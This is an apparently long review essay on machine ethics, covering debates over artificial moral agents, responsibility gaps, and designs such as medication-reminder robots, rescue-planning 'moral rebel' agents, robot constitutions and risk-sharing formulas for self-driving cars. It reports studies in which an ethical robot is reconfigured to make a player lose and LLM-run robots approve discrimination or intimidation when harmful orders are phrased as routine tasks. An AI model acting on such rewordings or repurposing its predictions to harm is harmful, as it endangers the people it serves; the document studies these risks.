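Their reply shows that moral reasoning could improve on a crude lock if the machine can learn the relevant facts. A car that starts for a woman in danger must also recognise a drunk driver who falsely claims to be in danger. If it can't, a lock with an emergency override that alerts the police might work better. The argument also assumes that the robot's moral software is secure, but researchers have shown in experiments that an ethical robot can be turned to harmful use.

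### Better moral reasoning than people's

The computer scientist James Gips wrote in 1994 that few people live as moral saints, but that a robot could. The argument is that good moral decisions require impartiality and consistency, which people often lack because they are tired, frightened or biased. A machine need not be any of these, so it could make some moral decisions better than people do. Arkin has made a similar case for military robots, which would not rape or pillage as some soldiers do. This example gives little support for building moral reasoning into robots, since a robot without any ethics software would have no motive to commit these crimes either.

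Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make three objections. First, calling machines "better" assumes a moral standard, but philosophers dispute whether moral truths exist and how anyone could know them. If a machine produced a supposedly new moral truth, we would have to take it on faith. Second, some philosophers and psychologists think that good moral judgement requires emotions, which machines lack. Third, practising moral judgement may be part of a good human life, and people who leave it to machines may lose the skill.

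Formosa and Ryan answer the first objection with the example of a car that must either hit a child or swerve into a tree and kill its occupant. A human driver would react by instinct, but a computer might have time to consider the moral reasons for each option. They think considering them before a life-and-death decision is better than ignoring them, whatever the status of moral truth. On emotions, they reply that people may need them to judge well, while machines might manage without them or with a software equivalent of guilt. They take the loss of skill seriously but expect that people will still have enough chances to practice.

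The car example supports less than it seems to, because considering moral reasons helps only if the machine weighs them reasonably well. A program that put far too much weight on its passenger's comfort could do worse than a frightened driver who simply brakes. Sison and Redín point out that Formosa and Ryan claim only that a moral agent *might* perform better. Consistency can also make matters worse, because every car in a fleet repeats the same error.

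Researchers can test the claim without first settling what moral truth is, by comparing machines with people on cases where nearly everyone agrees on the right answer. Such a test could not show that machines are better in disputed cases, where some enthusiasts most want their help.

### Understanding human morality

Gips also hoped that people would learn about ethics by trying to program it. A programmer has to state precisely what a moral theory leaves vague, and running the program shows what follows from those statements. If vagueness hides our moral assumptions, building moral machines should reveal them.

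Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people do not reason by moral theories. Psychological research suggests that emotions, evolutionary history and irrelevant details of a situation influence human moral judgement, so a machine built from a moral theory would reveal little about how people make moral judgements.

Formosa and Ryan cite the medical program MedEthEx as a counterexample. The Andersons, who built it, used machine learning to extract a principle from experts' judgements about cases, and they claim that nobody had stated this principle before. The example partly avoids the criticism because the program started from human judgements instead of a finished theory. The principle shows what those judgements had in common, but not what the experts were thinking or whether they were right.

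Sison and Redín accept that such work can teach us something, but doubt that this alone justifies building moral machines, since there may be other ways to learn the same things. The roboticist Alan Winfield, who contributed to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, treats the work purely as science. He models simple ethical behaviour to find out what an ethical machine would need, such as an ability to predict the consequences of its own and others' actions, and he remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world. The argument from understanding therefore supports laboratory research, but not selling moral robots.

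### Are moral machines inevitable?

Some machine ethicists think that moral machines are inevitable. They argue that robots will increasingly work in hospitals, in homes and on roads, where they cannot avoid moral decisions, so somebody will have to build robots that can make such decisions. Formosa and Ryan acknowledge that inevitability is not a reason in favour of anything; at most, it would make opposition pointless.

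Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept the first premise and reject the second. A machine can work where lives are at stake and leave the moral decisions to people, as Corti does with emergency calls. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car in an emergency has no time to hand the decision to a person.

Poulsen and colleagues disagree about whether moral machines are inevitable. Adam Poulsen rejects the claim but argues that a shortage of carers will make such machines useful. The Andersons say the inevitable machines are those that act on their own in ways that matter ethically, and they would keep people in charge where there is no agreement on the ethics. Fabio Fossa thinks the answer depends on the task, because automating a job that requires moral judgement from a person hands that judgement to the machine.

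Sison and Redín speak of a "false inevitability", because a car has to handle an emergency without a driver only if people choose to put driverless cars on the road, and legislators could have required a human driver. They compare moral machines with landmines, which governments are not obliged to use just because they exist. In 2021 they also cited Uber and Lyft, which had sold their stakes in self-driving cars, as evidence that commercial pressure was easing. Waymo's taxi service has since grown, so that example is out of date.

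The growth of robotaxis does not prove the inevitability claim because, as far as the companies have disclosed, the cars have no moral agents inside them. Fossa could answer that the companies have still handed moral decisions over to the cars. The remaining dispute is whether a machine that takes over such decisions must also reason about them.

### Safe machines and a moratorium on sales

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want engineers to build safe and reliable machines, call them "safe robots", and leave moral roles to people. They think moral reasoning would give a robot no essential function. They also worry that describing a care robot as moral invites lonely buyers to believe that the robot cares about them, which may help the company sell it.

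They therefore propose a moratorium on the sale of robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. This would protect users and the wider public until machine ethicists had produced better reasons, while academics could continue their research. A later paper, *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents*, challenges supporters to explain how moral machines would deliver the promised gains in social equality and human morality.

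The main published objection to the moratorium appeals to liberty. A legal ban restricts what people may make for a living and what they may buy, so whoever proposes it has to justify it. Showing that the arguments for a product are weak is not enough, because people do not normally need to prove that a product is necessary before selling it. If manufacturers exaggerate what their robots can do, the state can regulate advertising. If informed adults still want such a robot, banning it for their own good is paternalistic. Some self-help books also give false hopes of happiness, yet nobody proposes to ban them. Ordinary alcohol locks cannot reason and would also strand the woman fleeing her partner, but they do not seem to call for a ban either.

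This objection is strongest for a robot that affects only its buyer. It is weaker for a self-driving car, whose choices endanger cyclists who never agreed to the risk, and for a home care robot that records visitors. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins include indirect users and society at large among those they want to protect. Their proposal also has a practical weakness, because it covers only robots that someone *claims* can reason ethically. A company could avoid the moratorium by calling its robot an assistant, even if the robot is run by a large language model that weighs a patient's refusals against his health.

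### The neo-Aristotelian argument

Sison and Redín agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that nobody needs moral machines, but they think the deeper reason lies in what action is. They draw on Aristotle's distinction between *poiesis*, or production, and *praxis*, or action. Production aims at a result separate from the activity, as carpentry aims at a table. *Praxis* aims at acting well, and it forms the character of the person who acts. Someone who tells a difficult truth may achieve a good result, but she also becomes more honest.

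In their view, machines produce results but do not act, because a person has set the goal in the algorithm and the machine can choose only the means. Even if the algorithm expresses a moral rule, the machine follows it exactly as it would follow a mechanical one. On this view, a care robot that complies with a patient's refusal produces a respectful result without acting respectfully. They also reject the idea of an agent that is moral in only one domain, because a person who is fair only at work is not a fair person, whereas a chess program can be good at chess and nothing else.

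Formosa and Ryan could accept much of this. They defend machines without consciousness or free will, and the patient can refuse his tablets whether the robot "acts" or merely "produces". The argument is a stronger objection to the hope that machines will be morally better than people, because Aristotle thought good judgement was inseparable from good character. It is weaker for machines that learn, since their designers do not write every goal and rule. Sison and Redín would reply that people still set the training and its purpose. They nevertheless welcome Formosa and Ryan's advice to judge each use of AI in its context, which they compare to Aristotle's practical wisdom.

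### The responsibility gap

Sison and Redín also ask what anyone gains by giving moral decisions to a machine that cannot take responsibility for them. Matthias raised the underlying problem in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly to blame.

Matthias argued that we normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they control how it works. But a machine that learns from experience can behave in ways its maker cannot predict, even in principle, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could neither predict nor control. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

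Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. In his example, which *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* quotes, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no targeting error. If a human pilot had done this, a court would try him for a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

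- The designers built the weapon to make its own decisions, so they did not determine this one.
- The commanding officer ordered its use, but did not choose the target.
- The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would make no sense.

A war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for its deaths. Since none of the candidates for that responsibility is satisfactory, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

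Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest in reply that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. This would give victims somebody to hold to account, and it might make generals more careful. But a mother can pay for a window her child broke without being to blame for it, and agreeing to take the blame for a robot does not obviously make a person blameworthy either.

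Formosa and Ryan regard the gap as a practical problem for law and convention. Dog owners already answer for animals they don't fully control, and users of self-driving cars could pay a compulsory tax or insurance premium to cover the risks they impose. They admit that this may leave a "retribution gap", because insurance does not satisfy people who want to see an individual punished. The insurance scheme deals mainly with compensation, not blame.

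According to Reiter and colleagues, Amanda Sharkey argues that people cannot pass their responsibility on to a machine, because they always intervene somewhere in its creation or training and its output is never wholly independent of them. According to an AIhub article, computer scientists call a system autonomous if it works without a prompt at every step, whereas philosophers who follow Kant mean by autonomy the ability to give oneself moral law. Blaming a failure on a system's "autonomy" can therefore hide the human decisions about its training, permissions and use.

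Matthias could reply to Sharkey that contributing to a harm is not enough for blame. An engineer who took every reasonable precaution may have helped to cause an accident without being at fault. Sharkey's defenders can answer that releasing an unpredictable machine is itself a choice, and sometimes a reckless one. That answer works well for careless companies, but not for cases in which everyone was careful and someone still died. The two sides have yet to settle whether these cases are a special problem or simply accidents, like those that happen with bridges and medicines.

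Other philosophers think the problem is that too many people are responsible. In the Austin school bus incident of January 2026, they could blame the remote assistant, the engineers who made the car rely on the assistant's answer, and the managers who approved the service. But *Find the Gap* points out that large organisations can spread decisions so widely that hardly anyone has to answer to the victims. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because when every option is terrible, letting a machine choose may spare a person a heavy burden.

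The responsibility gap arises when a machine learns and acts unsupervised, whether or not it reasons morally. A self-driving car with no ethics software can create one, and so could the safe robots that van Wynsberghe and Robbins prefer, if they learn and act unsupervised. Calling a machine moral may still make the problem worse if it leads people to blame the machine instead of its makers, and psychologists have begun to test whether it does.

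### Moral disagreement

Programmers who want to build a moral machine have to give it a moral standard. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens, whom van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite, considers the project futile because no moral theory is generally accepted. A utilitarian car and a Kantian car could treat the same pedestrian differently, and many people would have good reason to object to whichever one the manufacturer chose.

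Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree about a great deal. Every plausible moral theory condemns killing for fun. More usefully for designers, some narrow domains have widely accepted standards, such as the laws of war and the main principles of medical ethics, and researchers have built their early moral machines in these domains. People also make moral decisions every day despite disagreement. They argue that disagreement makes it harder to decide how to build a moral machine but does not show that nobody should build one.

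The reply is more convincing for principles than for their weights. Nearly all doctors accept that a missed dose is bad and that a competent patient may refuse treatment. They may still disagree about how many refusals the robot should accept before it calls somebody, and a programmer has to enter a number. The comparison with human decisions is also imperfect, because one nurse may judge differently from another, whereas a manufacturer's judgement applies wherever its robots work. Reiter and colleagues call the long-term danger "normative lock-in", meaning that software could keep applying the moral views of one period or group even as society's views change.

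Several machine ethicists respond by limiting what the machine may decide. In a paper with colleagues, Adam Poulsen proposes that care robots make ethical decisions only within predetermined situations, and the Andersons would leave disputed questions to people. These limits meet the objection, but they also narrow the need for moral machines. People would decide the disputed questions, and a safe machine could follow a rule wherever people agree and can write one down. Moral agents are then most useful where people would agree about each case when they saw it, but cannot write a rule beforehand that covers all the cases.

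### Opinion among researchers

Reiter and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, give a rough measure of academic opinion. They searched Google Scholar for three phrases about artificial and robot moral agency and followed the citations in the papers they found. Of ten papers published between 2017 and 2024, one openly advocated developing moral machines (Formosa and Ryan), two opposed it (Sharkey; van Wynsberghe and Robbins), and seven were neutral.

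These numbers don't measure how opinion divides across the field. The sample is only ten papers, a single reviewer selected them, and the same philosopher wrote two of the seven neutral ones. The review also excluded technical work and user studies, which leaves out many of the people who build such machines. The ten papers don't include the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, whose eight contributors all consider the research valuable, or Sison and Redín's paper against the research. Reiter and colleagues themselves take a position near the middle, suggesting that moral machines may be best suited to helping people make ethical decisions rather than making them alone.

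## How is a robot programmed to weigh moral considerations?

Programmers can give an artificial moral agent its standards in three ways. In top-down design, they write a moral theory or a set of rules into the program in advance. In bottom-up design, the program learns from examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, without anyone having to state the theory behind them. Hybrid design combines the two. Tolmeijer and colleagues trace this division to a 2005 paper by Colin Allen and others. The boundaries are loose, and Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Computational Machine Ethics*, that one reader may call a system bottom-up where another calls it hybrid.

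Whatever its design, the robot has to list its possible actions, describe how each would affect people, and choose one. The designs differ mainly in where the standard for choosing comes from.

### Top-down design

The simplest example is Jeremy, an adviser program that applies utilitarianism. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe how it works in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. For each action, the user rates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for each person affected, from +2 to −2, and estimates how likely that result is. Jeremy converts each likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies it by the rating, adds up the products for everyone affected, and recommends the action with the highest total.

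When the elderly man refuses his heart tablets, the care robot can ask him again or let the matter drop. Asking again will very likely annoy him somewhat (−1 × 0.8 = −0.8) and may somewhat relieve his daughter (+1 × 0.5 = +0.5), for a total of −0.3. If the robot lets the matter drop, there is a small chance that he becomes very ill (−2 × 0.2 = −0.4). Asking again scores 0.1 higher, so the robot should do that. But if the daughter's relief is "not very likely" (0.2), the total for asking again falls to −0.6, and the robot should leave him alone. The calculation is exact, but the answer here depends on a guess about the daughter. Formulas that distribute risk between road users need similar estimates.

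Jeremy also does not account for rights. Most ethicists reject the theory it follows because it would permit killing one person to save several others, so some designers start from prohibitions instead. But a short list of rules also causes problems. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) recounts an Asimov story in which bullies order a robot to dismantle itself. The robot's laws require it to obey and forbid it to hurt the bullies in self-defence.

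Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots takes its constraints from a narrower field, the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may fire. The governor checks each action the robot's software proposes before the weapon can carry it out, and vetoes any that would break a constraint. If a constraint protected hospitals, for example, the governor would stop a strike on a tank parked beside one, however valuable the tank was as a target. But the veto depends on the robot's perception, so if the robot misidentifies the hospital as a barracks, the governor will let the strike go ahead.

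### Winfield's robots

Alan Winfield's robots choose what to do by predicting the consequences of each possible action. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu describe trials with small wheeled robots in an arena with an imaginary hole. One robot had the ethical software, and others stood in for people who did not notice the hole.

Before each move, the ethical robot simulated its possible actions and predicted where it and the "person" would end up. If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it chose the action safest for itself. Otherwise, it chose the action that left the person in the least danger, even if this put the robot at risk. It had no arms, so it rescued the person by driving into their path. The robot playing the person then turned aside to avoid a collision.

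With one person in danger, the robot made the rescue every time. Winfield's team then ran 33 trials with two people heading towards the hole at once. In 14 of them, both fell in. The robot kept recalculating as it drove, so it could set off towards one person, calculate that the other now needed more help, and turn round until it was too late to save either. The simulation was good enough for the task, but the decision rule didn't commit the robot to its first choice. A robot that picked one person at random and stuck to that choice would probably have done better.

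A more serious worry is that a robot that can predict what will hurt someone can use those predictions to cause harm as well as prevent it. In a later experiment, described in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) had humanoid robots play a guessing game. The ethical robot knew the right answer and used its predictions to steer the player away from a losing choice. Changing how the robot valued the outcomes made it compete for the prize, and with another such change it tried to make the player lose. Neither change required altering the software that predicted what would happen to the player. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse. This weakens the hope that moral software would stop people from using robots for wrongdoing, at least where the owner can edit the software.

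### Moral Rebel Agents

Commitment, which Winfield's robot lacked, is the main subject of a study published in September 2026. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, study "moral rebellion", meaning that a machine departs from a task its user assigned because it has a moral reason to. They set out four desiderata for such a machine:

- It responds to the tasks that users assign.
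- It takes opportunities to help other people.
- It respects prohibitions.
- It keeps the commitments it has accepted whenever it can.

They tested these in a simulated rescue. A vehicle moves over a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones and a safe haven. The user names one victim to rescue. Nobody can save a victim after 45 time units, and the vehicle can carry two people. It may enter a hazard zone, but each step into one counts as breaking a rule.

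All five versions of the vehicle have the same planning software and start with the same plan. They differ in when they may change it on the way. The amoral version goes straight for the assigned victim and ignores everything else. The deontic version does the same but replaces a step into a hazard zone with a safer one where it can. The utilitarian version looks for other victims within five cells and turns aside if this raises its score:

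U = 100 × rescued + 50 × on board − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

If a victim is waiting four clear cells away, the vehicle gains 50 points and loses 4 by picking them up, so it goes. A combined utilitarian-deontic version makes the same calculation but won't collect anyone from a hazard zone. The fifth version, called dutiful, also checks whether it could still reach its assigned victim in time after a detour. If not, it continues toward the assigned victim. It may make only one such detour per mission.

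In an example from Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, the user assigns the vehicle a victim called John, and it passes near another, Sheila. The utilitarian and combined versions detour for Sheila and miss John's deadline. The dutiful version leaves Sheila, picks up John, and then has time to pick up a third victim, Max.

Each version ran through the same 1,000 random scenarios twice. In one condition, entering a hazard cell took five extra units of time. In the other, it took no extra time but still counted as breaking the rule. The table gives the results for the second condition.

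| Version | Seeks other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned task | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful version rescued an average of 1.54 victims per mission, compared with 1.36 for the combined version, and neither entered a hazard zone. Checking the original commitment therefore saved more people overall and more of those the user had asked for. When hazards caused delays, the amoral version's success rate fell to 72.6%, below the deontic version's 81.3%, because its shortcuts made it late. The dutiful version succeeded 81.2% of the time and again rescued the most victims on average.

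The utilitarian version's poor performance is little evidence against utilitarianism, because the version's formula scores the situation only at the moment the extra victim comes aboard. If John will die ten minutes later because of the detour, the formula does not count his death against the detour, though a utilitarian who looked further ahead would.

The second condition shows that the hazard rule also has a drawback. The amoral version saved every assigned victim, while the two versions with the best record among the rebels lost almost one in five. The hazard zones cover up to 80 of the 400 cells, about the same proportion, so many of the lost victims may have been inside them. Whether a rescue robot should leave people in a burning room depends on the rule's purpose, which might be to protect an expensive vehicle or victims already on board. The simulation represents a violation only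 as a number, so the experiment can't settle whether obeying the rule was right.

### Hybrid design: the medication-reminder robot

Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson chose the duties for their medication-reminder robot in advance but let a program learn how to balance them. They began with MedEthEx, a program that advises doctors and nurses on whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind, the only dilemma it deals with.

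Three duties from medical ethics bear on the choice: to prevent harm, to do good, and to respect the patient's autonomy. MedEthEx scores both actions on each duty, with these meanings:

| Score | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Likely prevents severe harm | Likely improves the patient's life a lot | Accepts a fully autonomous refusal |
| +1 | Likely prevents some harm | Likely improves it somewhat | Accepts a refusal that is not fully autonomous |
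| 0 | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Not used |
| −1 | Likely leads to some avoidable harm | Gives up some improvement | Tries again to change the patient's mind |
| −2 | Likely leads to severe avoidable harm | Gives up a large improvement | Not used |

A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free enough from outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and from inner constraints, such as pain or irrational fear. Two levels of autonomy, three of harm and three of lost benefit make 18 possible cases.

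In one of them, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die without it. Accepting the refusal scores −2 on harm and +2 on autonomy, while trying again to persuade him scores +2 on harm and −1 on autonomy. The ethicists judged that the refusal should be accepted, because the decision concerns the patient's own body and he has made it freely.

The program learned from four cases like this one. It also received each case with the two actions swapped, as an example of a wrong answer. Its learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for a logical rule that fits a set of examples. The program starts with the rule that every action is preferable to every other, which covers both the right answers and the wrong ones. It then adds and refines conditions until the rule covers all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

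Under the resulting rule, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either lead to any harm or give up a large benefit. The rule also gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases.

A simpler program would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores, but Anderson and colleagues rejected fixed weights as too crude. Two cases show why. Let *h* be the weight of preventing harm and *a* the weight of autonomy, both positive. In the antibiotic case, accepting is 3 points better on autonomy and 4 points worse on harm, so the program reaches the right verdict only if 3*a* > 4*h*. In the second case, the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and the patient risks some harm. Trying again is 2 points better on harm and 2 points worse on autonomy, so the right verdict requires *h* > *a*. No pair of positive weights satisfies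 both conditions. The learned rule gets both cases right because it treats a fully autonomous refusal as decisive instead of as a large number.

The achievement is modest in other ways. A machine that looked up all 18 answers in a list written by hand would behave identically. The learned rule adds only a short reason that the machine can give for its answer. The verdicts came from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, so the rule is only as sound as their judgement.

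The Andersons then put a version of the rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot that could walk to a patient, bring the tablets, talk, and e-mail an overseer, usually a doctor. The doctor first tells the robot when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could cause and how soon, and how much benefit the patient could lose and how soon. Nao uses these figures to calculate how the scores for acting and for waiting change over time.

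Suppose that a heart tablet is due at 8:00, and that missing it would cause severe harm (2 points) after eight hours. The score for acting then rises by 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 points an hour, and the score for waiting falls by the same amount. Suppose also that a gap of one point on harm is enough to justify interrupting the patient, and that the scores for notifying the doctor start from zero when he refuses. The figures are made up and the procedure is simplified, but the day would go like this:

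| Time | Choice | Acting | Waiting | Gap | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Remind or wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | Waits |
| 9:00 | Remind or wait | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | Waits |
| 10:00 | Remind or wait | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | Reminds him; he refuses |
| 11:00 | Notify or wait | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 | Leaves him alone |
| 12:00 | Notify or wait | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | E-mails the doctor |

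The robot stops reminding the man after his refusal at 10:00 and e-mails the doctor at noon, four hours before the harm would be severe. If the harm came twice as fast, the robot would remind him at 9:00 and e-mail the doctor at 10:00. For a vitamin pill that prevents no harm and does little good, the robot would never contact the doctor.

The doctor makes much of the moral judgement when she chooses which figures to enter. If she entered "some harm" (1 point) instead of "severe harm", the gap would grow half as fast, and the robot would not alert her until 16:00, after the harm had happened.

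The rule also changed between the adviser and the robot. As Anderson and Anderson state it for Nao, the robot should challenge a refusal whenever failing to do so would allow harm or give up a great deal of the patient's welfare. This version drops the condition that the refusal is not fully autonomous, and the robot assumes that its patient is a competent adult. So MedEthEx would accept the religious man's decision about his antibiotic, but Nao would report him to his doctor. One argument for this is that a small robot can hardly tell a settled conviction from a passing fear, while a doctor can find out by talking to him. But a patient who wanted to keep his refusal private could not do so.

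In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, the Andersons give doctors a further role. They say the robot should refuse to serve the fourth glass of wine and contact the patient's doctor if the doctor has left instructions to do so, perhaps because heavy drinking would be a sign of depression or would interfere with the patient's medicines. Such instructions make the robot easier to predict and return the decision to a person, who makes it in advance.

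*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes a later robot with more actions to choose from. It has six: charge its battery, remind the patient, engage with the patient, warn the patient, notify someone, and look for a task. The robot scores each action on seven duties, including keeping commitments, staying ready for work and respecting autonomy. In the paper's example, reminding scores +1 on keeping commitments, while the other five actions score −1. Warning the patient lowers the autonomy score by one point, and notifying someone lowers it by two. With these scores, the robot chooses to remind the patient. The scores depend on ten things the robot can perceive, such as a low battery, a refused dose or a patient who has not moved for a long time. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), by the same team, describes a robot they built both in simulation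 and as a physical machine.

But people do not always refuse openly. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a simulated version of the dilemma in which a resident puts off the first reminder and acknowledges the second, but the robot detects that the tablet is still there. He may have forgotten again, or said yes to make the robot go away. The robot could remind him again, mentioning his health and leaving the choice to him, which would be kind if he forgot but nagging if he didn't.

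### Bottom-up design and robots run by language models

The first bottom-up systems were small. In 2005 Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed searching the web for what people had considered acceptable and using statistics to answer new questions. A year later, Marcello Guarini trained a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units, on cases of killing and letting die. Each case had a motive, a consequence and a verdict. Training adjusted the connections until the network's outputs matched the verdicts. The network then produced plausible answers for new cases, but it could not produce reasons for them.

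A large language model uses both ideas on a much larger scale, since it learns from what people write about right and wrong and from their ratings of its answers. Nobody has listed the duties or said how to rank them. To run a robot, engineers give the model a description of the scene and a list of the robot's skills. The model writes a plan, and other software turns each step into movement.

Google DeepMind has tried to restore some of this with written rules. Its AutoRT system (2024), which directed a fleet of office robots, gave the language model a "robot constitution". The first rules followed Asimov's laws, and others excluded tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The model proposed tasks and then checked them against the rules. This is a kind of hybrid design, because people write the rules and the model learns to interpret them through training.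 It is much vaguer than the Andersons' version, because the model has to determine what counts as a sharp object or a risk.

To test how well such rules work, DeepMind researchers built a benchmark called ASIMOV, with situations based on real images and hospital injury reports (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*). They also had a model write constitutions from such data and amend rules that lacked nuance. With the best of these constitutions, the model agreed with human judgements in 84.3% of cases, more than with human-written rules or no constitution. This figure doesn't show how often a household robot would go wrong, because the researchers deliberately filled the benchmark with undesirable situations. In September 2025, DeepMind released an expanded version whose additions include video.

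Models without such safeguards did much worse in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), a study by Hundt, Azeem and colleagues. They asked several language models how a robot should treat people of different backgrounds, and whether it should carry out various instructions. Some outputs labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people as untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. Models also accepted instructions to take away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane, and some approved of a robot brandishing a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers.

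The models gave these answers in text, and no robot threatened anyone. The models were also older than those of 2026, which may refuse more of the same requests. But the results do show that a language model can classify threatening people as wrong in one conversation and approve of it in another, where the instruction describes the act as an ordinary task. The ethical governor doesn't have this weakness, because it vetoes every action it detects as a breach, however someone words the order.

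Other learning robots use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results. Designers can add a reward for good conduct, and the program then learns which actions bring that reward. Knoks and Slavkovik warn that agents trained on human feedback cannot repeat their good behaviour in new environments. For example, a care robot that learned in one flat to leave a woman alone while she slept in an armchair may have learned only to stay away from that armchair.

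### Testing a machine's moral choices

Engineers can test whether a machine follows its rules. For example, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues counted steps into hazard zones, and three of their five versions took none. Testing whether the rules are right is harder, and the field has no agreed way to do it. Zhong and colleagues list how to evaluate moral machines as one of five open questions. They distinguish judging a machine against what it ought to do (a normative standard) from judging it against what people would do (a descriptive standard).

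The normative standard requires a moral theory, and philosophers have not agreed on one. *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next*, an abstract from Georgia Tech's robot laboratory, proposes giving a robot three theories instead of one: utilitarianism, Kant's ethics, and the prima facie duties of W. D. Ross. When the theories conflict, simulated moral emotions such as guilt or compassion would determine the robot's choice. The plan was to test the robot by comparing its choices with those of people in similar situations. This test uses the descriptive standard, so a robot that matched people perfectly would also share their mistakes.

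Colin Allen and two colleagues suggested a test of this sort in 2000. Judges would read pairs of descriptions, one of a person's conduct in a dilemma and one of a machine's, and say which was less moral. The machine would pass if judges did not pick its conduct as less moral significantly more often than the person's. The Andersons think ordinary human conduct is too low a standard and would compare the machine with a trained ethicist instead. This makes the test narrower, because MedEthEx learned from ethicists' verdicts, and its agreement with ethicists on further cases mainly shows that it learned well.

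The Andersons avoid part of the problem by leaving disputed cases to people. But Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that deciding not to act is also a moral choice. For example, if a care robot does nothing because experts disagree about whether it should pour someone a fourth glass of wine, it has in effect refused to pour it.

Tests of behaviour also don't reveal the machine's reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik describe someone who can either buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. Donating because people are dying is a correct response to the situation, but donating because most doctors have brown eyes is not, even though the charity receives the same amount. A machine that is right for an irrelevant reason will go wrong when the irrelevant detail changes. An inspector can read the reason directly in the Andersons' rule, but with a language model she has to vary the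 details one at a time to see whether the answer changes, and she cannot try them all.

Written descriptions of these machines can leave their moral basis unclear. In a survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, two philosophers and a computer scientist classified each machine by moral theory. After several rounds of discussion, they still could not agree on four of the papers and labelled them "ambiguous".

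## How can a self-driving car be programmed to share out risk?

A self-driving car shifts risk between people whenever it chooses a path. For example, it might give a cyclist more room by moving towards oncoming traffic. Engineers can control this trade-off through the formula the software uses to compare paths. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, argues that companies create artificial moral agents when they program ethical considerations into such decisions.

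### How a planner chooses a path

The planner is the part of the software that determines where the car will be, and how fast it will be going, over the next few seconds. A common design works in four steps:

1. The planner generates many candidate paths, which differ in direction and speed.
2. It predicts where other road users could go and how likely each movement is.
3. It sets aside paths that the car cannot physically drive or that lead to a collision, and gives each remaining path a cost.
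4. The car starts along the cheapest path, and the planner begins again.

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a planner that plans two seconds ahead and repeats these steps ten times a second.

The cost is usually a weighted sum of factors such as delay, hard braking and straying from the middle of the lane. The weights determine how much of one the car will accept to avoid another. A designer can add a moral standard as a limit, which rules out a path whatever its advantages, much as a deontological prohibition would. Adding the standard as a cost is closer to consequentialism, because a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

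### Five principles in one formula

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, use both methods. Their planner, which the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023, has one limit and four cost terms, all based on risk. They define a person's risk on a given path as

R = p × H

where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the estimated harm to that person, from 0 to 1. They estimate *H* from US crash records as the probability that the collision would cause a serious injury, so *R* is roughly the person's chance of being seriously injured.

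The harm estimate depends heavily on how much the crash would change the person's speed. Suppose a 2,000-kilogram car travelling at 30 km/h hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with her bicycle. Her speed changes by 2,000 ÷ 2,090 × 30, or about 29 km/h, while the car's changes by about 1 km/h. The estimate also accounts for where the impact occurs and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It deliberately leaves out age, gender and damage to property.

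The four cost terms are:

- Total risk: the average of everyone's risk. Minimising it is the utilitarian part of the formula.
- Equality: the average difference in risk between each pair of people.
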